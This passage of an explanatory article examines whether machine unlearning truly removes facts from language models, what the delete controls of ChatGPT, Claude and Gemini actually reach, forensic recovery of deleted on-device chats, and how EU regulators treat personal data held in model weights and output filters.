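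AUBench doesn't establish that an agent read a forgotten fact from a record, although an agent very plausibly could, since memory is meant for answering from records. If the caption is right, the results show instead that memory can make up for some of the damage from unlearning. On the retain set, Qwen's score after KL minimisation rose from 19.1% to 48.8% with memory, above the 43.4% it had before unlearning. The researchers didn't test the original models with memory, so it's unclear how much of the damage remained.

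### Removed or only suppressed

An unlearned model may still hold a fact in its weights even if it answers like a model that was never taught it. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested whether researchers can detect this. He taught two small models the birth cities of invented people, then made versions in which he knew whether the facts remained. One version had never learned the cities of 48 of the people. In another, he applied NPO only to the upper layers, so the lower layers still held everything they had learned.

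Answers to direct and reworded questions couldn't reliably distinguish these versions, but probes of the models' internal states could. Relearning could too. In that test, Kaleem retaught a model half of the forgotten cities and checked whether it also improved on the other half.

He then applied NPO to whole models, and these two tests gave conflicting results. The probes found no sign of the cities, or nearly none, but the models relearned them faster than a never-taught model did, which suggests that some trace remained. The models also gave the correct city a far lower probability than a never-taught model would, at least ten billion times lower on average for Qwen3-0.6B. Some of that drop was general damage, because it also occurred for people whom no version had learned about, but it was larger for the forgotten people. The larger drop also suggests a remaining trace, since a model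 that had never learned where someone was born would not single out the correct city for a low probability.

The same thing may have happened in AUBench. After NPO, Qwen's score on questions about the authors' names fell from 51.0% to 1.7%. There are only ten such questions, but a model that had never learned about the authors would probably have scored higher just by repeating words from the question.

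Kaleem's models had at most 0.6 billion parameters, and each fact was a single word. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found hidden knowledge in larger models, including one with 7 billion parameters. They trained a small decoder to turn a model's internal state at a given layer into text. In one example, a model that had unlearned a set of news articles gave 2004 as the year of Elton John's stag party, but the decoder produced the correct year, 2005. They also recovered forgotten content from TOFU models. A full decoder can find information that a simple probe misses, so a probe finding nothing is weak evidence of removal.

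Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, located groups of parameters that encode particular concepts in two open models and found that existing unlearning methods barely changed them. Deleting those parameters directly removed the knowledge rather than just suppressing it, but this requires finding the right parameters first.

Ordinary training can hide facts too. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a model that learned new facts one after another until it could no longer answer questions about some of the earlier ones. Learning those earlier facts had raised the probability the model gave to statements of them, and about 69% of that increase remained.

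### When to change the weights

Unlearning is worth considering if the fact came from training, someone has a good reason to remove it, and whoever handles the request controls the weights. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on old support tickets, and a customer asks for her tickets to be removed. Much as in TOFU, the company knows exactly where the model learned the facts. But rather than use unlearning, it would do better to go back to the model it started from and repeat the fine-tuning without her tickets. For a small run, this is affordable and leaves no trace of them in the weights.

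Unlearning is needed more when a fact comes from a model's original training, because repeating that training is usually too expensive. TOFU tests only facts learned in fine-tuning, and facts learned from web text are likely to be harder to remove. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) found that unlearning is harder if the model learned a fact in several wordings, or in the same passage as facts it should keep. Biographical facts on the web often meet both conditions.

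Unlearning a document also shouldn't remove everything in it. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, in *DUSK*, point out that a model retrained without the document would still know anything in it that also appears in the remaining data. Unlearning an article about Paris shouldn't make a model forget that Paris is in France. Maini and colleagues expect unlearning requests to come mainly from private people who appear in only a few training documents. Unlearning is also least likely to damage other knowledge in these cases.

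Memory deletion is the right tool for anything an agent learned in use, such as a client's preferences. If a fact is in both the weights and the memory, the operator has to remove it from both, and also block or remove any documents in which the agent could look it up.

Testing a model with its external memory turned off can show whether the weights need changing. If the model then does no better than one that never learned the fact, the operator has little reason to risk the damage unlearning can do. Developers who train a model from scratch can avoid some of that damage by keeping specific facts in a database, as Feldman and colleagues did.

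## What the delete controls of consumer chatbots reach

People who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini have only the controls in the settings menu for deleting information, and each control deletes something different. They can't change the model's weights or inspect the company's storage. Suppose a user mentions in a chat that she will leave her job in May, and the assistant saves this as a memory. The company now holds the fact in the chat log and the memory, and perhaps also in a summary, a backup and a collection of chats for training. She can delete the memory, delete the chat or turn memory off.

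The companies' help and privacy pages describe what each control does. These descriptions are policy statements, not test results, and the research systems in earlier sections often failed to delete what they were supposed to.

### ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, as it stood in late October 2026, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's Library and connected apps such as Gmail. An older version of the feature keeps a list of separate memories, while the newer one continually updates a broader summary. Some users can switch between the two.

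| ChatGPT | She deletes the memory | She deletes the chat | She turns memory off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | ChatGPT stops using it, but OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days | Stays until she deletes it | No promise of deletion, unless she chooses "Delete and turn off memory" |
| Memory summary | She may need to remove the fact here too | No stated deadline for removing the fact | "Delete and turn off memory" deletes what the summary shows |
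| Chat log | Stays | Leaves her account at once and OpenAI's systems within 30 days, with exceptions | Stays |
| Backups | No stated period | No stated period for chats | No stated period |
| Future training | Depends on a separate setting | A copy with her identity removed may remain | Depends on a separate setting |

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* sets out the rules for chat logs, with exceptions for chats that OpenAI has already separated from the user's account and chats that it must keep for security or legal reasons. OpenAI mentions backups only for Library files, in a passage about business customers, and says the backups may hold a deleted file for up to 30 more days.

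According to the headline of *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026), a memory summary can survive for 30 days after the user deletes the chat behind it. The headline cites OpenAI's help center, but OpenAI gives no such limit. It mentions 30 days for logs of saved memories that the user has deleted. Also, when a user turns off Reference chat history, the setting that lets ChatGPT use past conversations, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from those conversations for deletion within 30 days. Neither rule covers a user who only deletes a chat. In that case a separate saved memory has no expiry date, so the headline understates the problem. The article reports both rules correctly further down, and it opens with an assistant mentioning a detail months after the user deleted the chat.

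Deleting only the memory leaves the fact in the old chat, and if Reference chat history is on, ChatGPT may pick it up from there. OpenAI therefore tells users to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and then to check the summary, archived chats, Library files and connected apps. Turning memory off and on again can also bring a fact back, because ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in the history.

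The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a fact up but doesn't delete the source. Users also can't confirm a deletion by reading the memory summary, which OpenAI says may omit details that ChatGPT can still use.

### Claude

In 2026, Anthropic changed how deleting a chat affects Claude's memory. Under the older design, Claude summarized a user's chats, updated the summary every 24 hours, and dropped information from deleted chats. The newer design saves separate topics while the user chats. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, in its late August 2026 version, states that deleting a conversation no longer removes the memory entries that came from it.

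| Claude | She deletes the memory | She deletes the chat | She turns memory off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | Claude loses the topic | Stays until she deletes it | "Pause" keeps it unused, and "Reset" deletes it for good |
| Memory summary | Ordinary chats have topics instead, but each project has its own summary | No stated rule for project summaries | "Reset" also deletes project memories |
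| Chat log | Stays | Leaves her history at once and Anthropic's storage within 30 days, with exceptions | Stays |
| Backups | No stated period | No stated period | No stated period |
| Future training | Depends on a separate setting | Anthropic will not use the chat for future models | Depends on a separate setting |

The retention periods for chats come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, as it stood in July 2026. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a chat as breaking the company's usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the systems' scores for the chat for up to seven.

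On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats. If a user deletes the memory topic about her job but keeps the chat where she mentioned it, Claude could find the information again when she asks what they discussed in spring. Chat search and memory have separate switches.

Pausing memory in Claude works differently from turning memory off in ChatGPT. Claude never adds conversations from the paused period to its memory, even after the user switches memory back on. When the owner of a company account turns Claude's memory off, Anthropic immediately deletes the memories of everyone in the organisation.

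Claude also makes some deletions unnecessary by not saving the information. By default, it doesn't save information about topics such as health, religion or politics. If a user allows this and later withdraws permission, Claude deletes the sensitive items it has saved. It never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even on request. These limits apply only to the memory, so the chat log still contains whatever the user typed.

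### Gemini

Gemini's memory summary, the newest of these controls, shows users what Gemini has gathered about them and lets them edit or delete parts of it. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reports that Google officially offers it only to US adults with a paid plan, but that it also worked on a free account elsewhere. Gemini separately keeps instructions that users have asked it to remember, which Google calls "Saved info" in some regions.

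The next table follows Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the accompanying questions and answers, which Google last updated on 26 October.

| Gemini | She deletes the fact from the summary | She deletes the chat | She turns memory off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved instructions | Stay until she deletes them | Stay until she deletes them | Stay until she deletes them |
| Memory summary | Loses the fact | Gemini stops using the chat to personalise replies, with no stated deadline | No promise of deletion |
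| Chat log | Stays | Disappears from view, but copies that human reviewers have seen stay for up to three years | Stays |
| Backups | Up to six months | Up to six months | No deletion, so no period |
| Future training | Depends on the "Keep activity" setting | Deletion doesn't reach the reviewed copies | Depends on the "Keep activity" setting |

The six months come from the rules Google applies to all its services, including Gemini. Under those rules, removing data from the main storage systems usually takes about two months, often including up to a month in which Google can undo an accidental deletion. Encrypted backups can last longer.

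Human reviewers read some of the chats to rate Gemini's replies. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before it reaches outside reviewers, so deleting the chat later doesn't remove the reviewers' copy. But if our user typed her name and her employer's name into the chat, the text may still identify her.

Gemini does more than its rivals to delete old chats automatically. Google deletes activity after 18 months by default, and users can shorten this to three months. According to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*, deleting a chat also deletes the matching entry in the activity record.

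Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, tried Gemini's new control for deleting personal facts. Gemini had retained from a conversation in Afrikaans that she had two cats. After she typed "Remove the fact that I have two cats" into the summary's text box, Gemini could no longer say how many cats she had, but its answers still showed that she had changed something about cats. For a more sensitive subject, such as a pregnancy, a record that the user had removed a fact would reveal nearly as much as the fact itself. This was one informal trial, and Ellis tested only what Gemini would output, not what Google still stored.

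### Deleted chats on a phone

In October 2026 Georgia Tech publicised research on recovering deleted chatbot conversations. The paper, *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics* by Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues, covers Android apps that run a small model entirely on the phone, not ChatGPT and similar services. Xu lists it among the papers of a security conference held in May.

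"Memory" here means the phone's working memory. To continue a conversation, an app keeps the conversation's text there as tokens, along with the cached intermediate results the model computed from them. When a user deletes a chat, the app discards its reference to this data, but the data stays in memory until the phone reuses the space.

The researchers tested ten apps with three small models and two context sizes, 60 combinations in all. In each, they fed the model more than 1,000 tokens of invented project notes, although its context could hold only 256 or 512. They then deleted the chat and copied the app's working memory. They recovered everything that had been in the context at the time of deletion, and also an average of 38% of the older tokens, which the model itself could no longer use. (The abstract gives 32.6% for the tokens, but in the detailed results that is the figure for the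 cache.)

The researchers also loaded the recovered data into a new session and asked the model to list the notes. It listed an average of 46 of the 94 notes they had originally entered. Only 27 had still been in the context before the deletion.

The revived model gave the same pattern of right and wrong answers as the original session. Xu and colleagues argue that investigators can therefore treat its answers as credible evidence, but the match shows that they restored the session faithfully, not that the answers are true. When they asked 150 questions about things nobody had told the model, such as a client's passphrase, it made up an answer to 26. The recovered text is much better evidence than any answer the model gives afterwards.

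The method needs a copy of the phone's working memory taken while the app is still running, and new conversations gradually overwrite the old data. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run their main models on company servers, so the study doesn't show that anyone can recover chats deleted from them. It does show that the context can leave a third kind of copy to delete, besides those in the weights and the external memory.

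### How a chat gets into the weights

A user's chat can affect the weights of a later model if the company trains on it, so the timing of a deletion matters. Suppose a user mentions her job in a chat on 3 March. The company adds the chat to a training set on 1 April, starts training on 15 April and releases the new model in July. If she deletes the chat on 20 March, it never enters the training set. If she deletes it in May, the training run is already using it. If she deletes it in August, the released model has already trained on it, and her deletion can affect only later models.

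Anthropic states that it won't use a deleted chat to train future models, but that the data remains in training runs already under way and in models already trained. Neither OpenAI nor Google lists changes to existing models among the effects of its delete controls.

All three companies let users opt out of training, through settings that have nothing to do with memory.

| Company | What to turn off | Effect | What it doesn't use anyway |
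|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Improve the model for everyone" | OpenAI stops using chats and remembered information to improve its models | Temporary chats, and business and education accounts by default |
| Anthropic | The model improvement setting | No future training on earlier or new chats | Incognito chats |
| Google | "Keep activity" | No training on future chats | Temporary chats |

OpenAI may train on remembered information as well as on chats, so if the setting is on, a saved memory that remains after its chat is deleted could still enter a training set. The fact could also get there through a new chat, if ChatGPT mentions her departure while helping with something else. A temporary chat is protected from training only while it stays temporary. The user can save it later, which makes it a regular chat, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

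If a user allows training on her chats, Anthropic may keep them in its training systems for up to five years, without her identity. It says it won't train future models on a chat she deletes, but doesn't specify whether deleting the chat also removes the copy in those systems.

Users lose more by opting out with Google than with the others. "Keep activity" is on by default for adults, and turning it off also disconnects Gemini from services such as Gmail and Google Docs and stops it saving chats. Google still keeps new chats for 72 hours so that Gemini can respond, and it may use chats to produce anonymised data whatever the setting.

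Sending feedback is an exception that users can trigger by accident. If someone with "Keep activity" off sends feedback on a reply, Google also collects up to 24 hours of their recent chats, may use them to improve its models, and keeps what reviewers see for up to three years. Anthropic keeps the data associated with feedback, such as a thumbs-up, for five years.

A model trained on only one chat about a job may be unable to repeat anything from it, since models rarely learn a fact well from a single mention. But the user can't check this, and the company would find it hard to prove. Opting out of training before typing anything private is more reliable than deleting the chat afterwards.

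### The order to keep deleted chats

The companies all reserve the right to keep deleted data when the law requires it, and in 2025 OpenAI had to do so for most ChatGPT users at once.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they infringed its copyright by training on its articles, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted to search ChatGPT's replies for copied passages. They argued that OpenAI was destroying evidence each time it deleted a chat, and that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete theirs. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge at the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and those that privacy laws required it to delete.

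The order applied to the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and to developers who used OpenAI's models without an agreement that nothing would be stored. It didn't apply to the Enterprise and Edu versions. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld it in June. In October, Wang approved an agreement between the parties that ended the general duty to preserve logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and continue preserving logs from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

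For more than four months, a user could delete a chat and see it disappear while OpenAI kept a copy. Testing ChatGPT's answers would not have revealed the copies, because OpenAI stored them separately and said only a small legal and security team could open them. The order concerned records and did not affect the weights.

### A person the model knows from public text

The controls described so far cover what users tell a chatbot, so they don't help someone the model learned about from public text. Suppose a company trained its model on old newspaper articles about a retired swimmer who once won a national title. The articles give her results, her home town and the name of her former husband. If she has never used the chatbot, she has no saved memories to delete. If she has used it, she can delete every memory and chat in her account, and the model will still be able to name her former husband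 to anyone who asks.

Lawyers also tend to treat saved user data differently from what a model has learned in training. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, point out that what a chatbot application saves about its users is typically kept in storage that the company can search, so it may look like a conventional database of personal information, with the usual duties to correct and delete. The contents of a trained model are much harder to treat this way.

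In the European Union, the swimmer can rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 17 gives people a right to have a company erase their personal data in certain situations, such as when the company no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully. Article 21 also lets people object when a company processes their data on the basis of "legitimate interests", without asking for consent. Google, for example, states that it uses information from publicly accessible sources on this basis. After an objection, the company must stop processing the data and, under Article 17, erase it, unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests.

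The company normally has one month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex. It can refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, among other exceptions. A regulator might well let the company keep the swimmer's results, since they are part of the history of a public competition, but not her former husband's name.

If the company still has the newspaper articles in its training collection, it can delete them or leave them out of the next training run. It is harder to say whether the law also applies to the model's weights.

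### When a model contains personal data

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. The GDPR applies to information about an identifiable person and not to anonymous information, so the Board had to decide when a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

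Its answer is that authorities must judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify, directly or indirectly, the people whose data went into it, or obtain their personal data by asking it questions, whether on purpose or by accident. This judgment must take into account all the means that someone could reasonably be expected to use. The company has to document why it believes its model passes. Relevant evidence includes how it selected and cleaned the training data, and how well the model resists attacks that try to extract that data.

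The memory-off test from earlier sections is a good start for the swimmer. If the model names her former husband with memory and web search turned off, and the name is too unusual to guess, anyone can extract the information by asking. The model then fails the Board's second condition, at least for her data. If the model doesn't name him, that alone doesn't show that it is anonymous, because more thorough methods can recover facts that ordinary questions miss.

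According to the opinion, if a company trained a model on personal data unlawfully, authorities may impose a fine, restrict the processing for a time, or order the company to erase part of the training data. If that isn't possible, they may order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. The Board mentions output filters among the safeguards that may count in a company's favour, along with procedures that let people report that a model has memorised their data so that the company can consider unlearning. The opinion doesn't explain how to erase one person's data from the weights.

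### A complaint about a date of birth

noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, had already tested the matter in a complaint against OpenAI. It filed the complaint with the Austrian authority in April 2024 on behalf of a public figure whom it didn't name. ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for him instead of admitting that it didn't know. He asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date and to disclose what data it held on him.

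According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date. It said it could block ChatGPT from answering certain prompts, such as his name, but this would block everything about him, not only the date. noyb argued that technical limits don't excuse a company from the GDPR's accuracy requirement, and that a system that can't give accurate information about people shouldn't generate information about them.

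The Austrian authority passed the complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. In March 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission said that it had received the complaint in September 2024 and was still handling it. It is unclear whether the commission has ruled since.

The case is harder than erasing a stored fact. If the man's date of birth was never public, the weights may hold no date for him, and ChatGPT's answer may have been a guess. OpenAI would then have to train the model to respond that the date is unknown, or block the answer before it reaches the user.

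### Output filters

When OpenAI offered to block the name, it was describing an output filter, which is software that checks a reply before or while the user sees it and stops the reply if it contains something on a list. A filter takes little work to add, takes effect immediately and, unlike unlearning, leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

But the fact remains in the weights. A filter on the swimmer's name might not catch a question about "the woman who won the 200 metres that year". If the company releases the weights, others can run them without the filter. The company also has to keep her name on a list to continue blocking it.

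Filters can also block the wrong people. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and fixed the problem. Several other names caused the same error, including Brian Hood, the name of an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had earlier claimed that Hood went to prison over a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. Blocking his name stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false story, but also from writing about anyone else named Brian Hood.

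A narrower filter would block only a combination, such as the swimmer's name together with her former husband's. That would leave her results available and avoid affecting most people who share her name, but the filter would be easier to evade, for example by asking for his initials.

### Where the regulators differ

In a discussion paper of July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority took the view most favourable to the companies. It argued that a language model doesn't store personal data, because its weights hold only statistical relations between fragments of words. On this view, people have no right to have data erased from the model itself. They still have rights over what goes into the chatbot and what comes out, so a filter could fully satisfy an erasure request.

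Five months later, the Board did not accept this as a general rule, since its opinion treats some models as containing personal data. The evidence in earlier sections favours the Board's view, because models can reproduce many specific facts from their weights, which is what the opinion's second condition tests for.

In recommendations from February 2025, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, accepted that cost or technical difficulty can sometimes justify refusing a deletion request. Where a model contains personal data, the CNIL prefers that the company retrain it, unless that would be disproportionate, and allows the company to handle several requests in one retraining. Otherwise the company can use filters, provided they are effective. The CNIL would rather see general rules that prevent a model from giving out personal data than a blacklist of the people who complained.

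The swimmer would therefore get different results depending on whose view prevailed. Under Hamburg's view, the company could filter its replies and leave the weights as they are. The CNIL would probably accept a filter for now, because retraining a large model for one person is likely to be disproportionate. But it would expect the company to consider her request when it next trains a model. noyb would not accept the cost of a correction as an excuse. None of these outcomes would remove the old newspaper articles from the web, where a chatbot with a search tool could still find her former husband's name.
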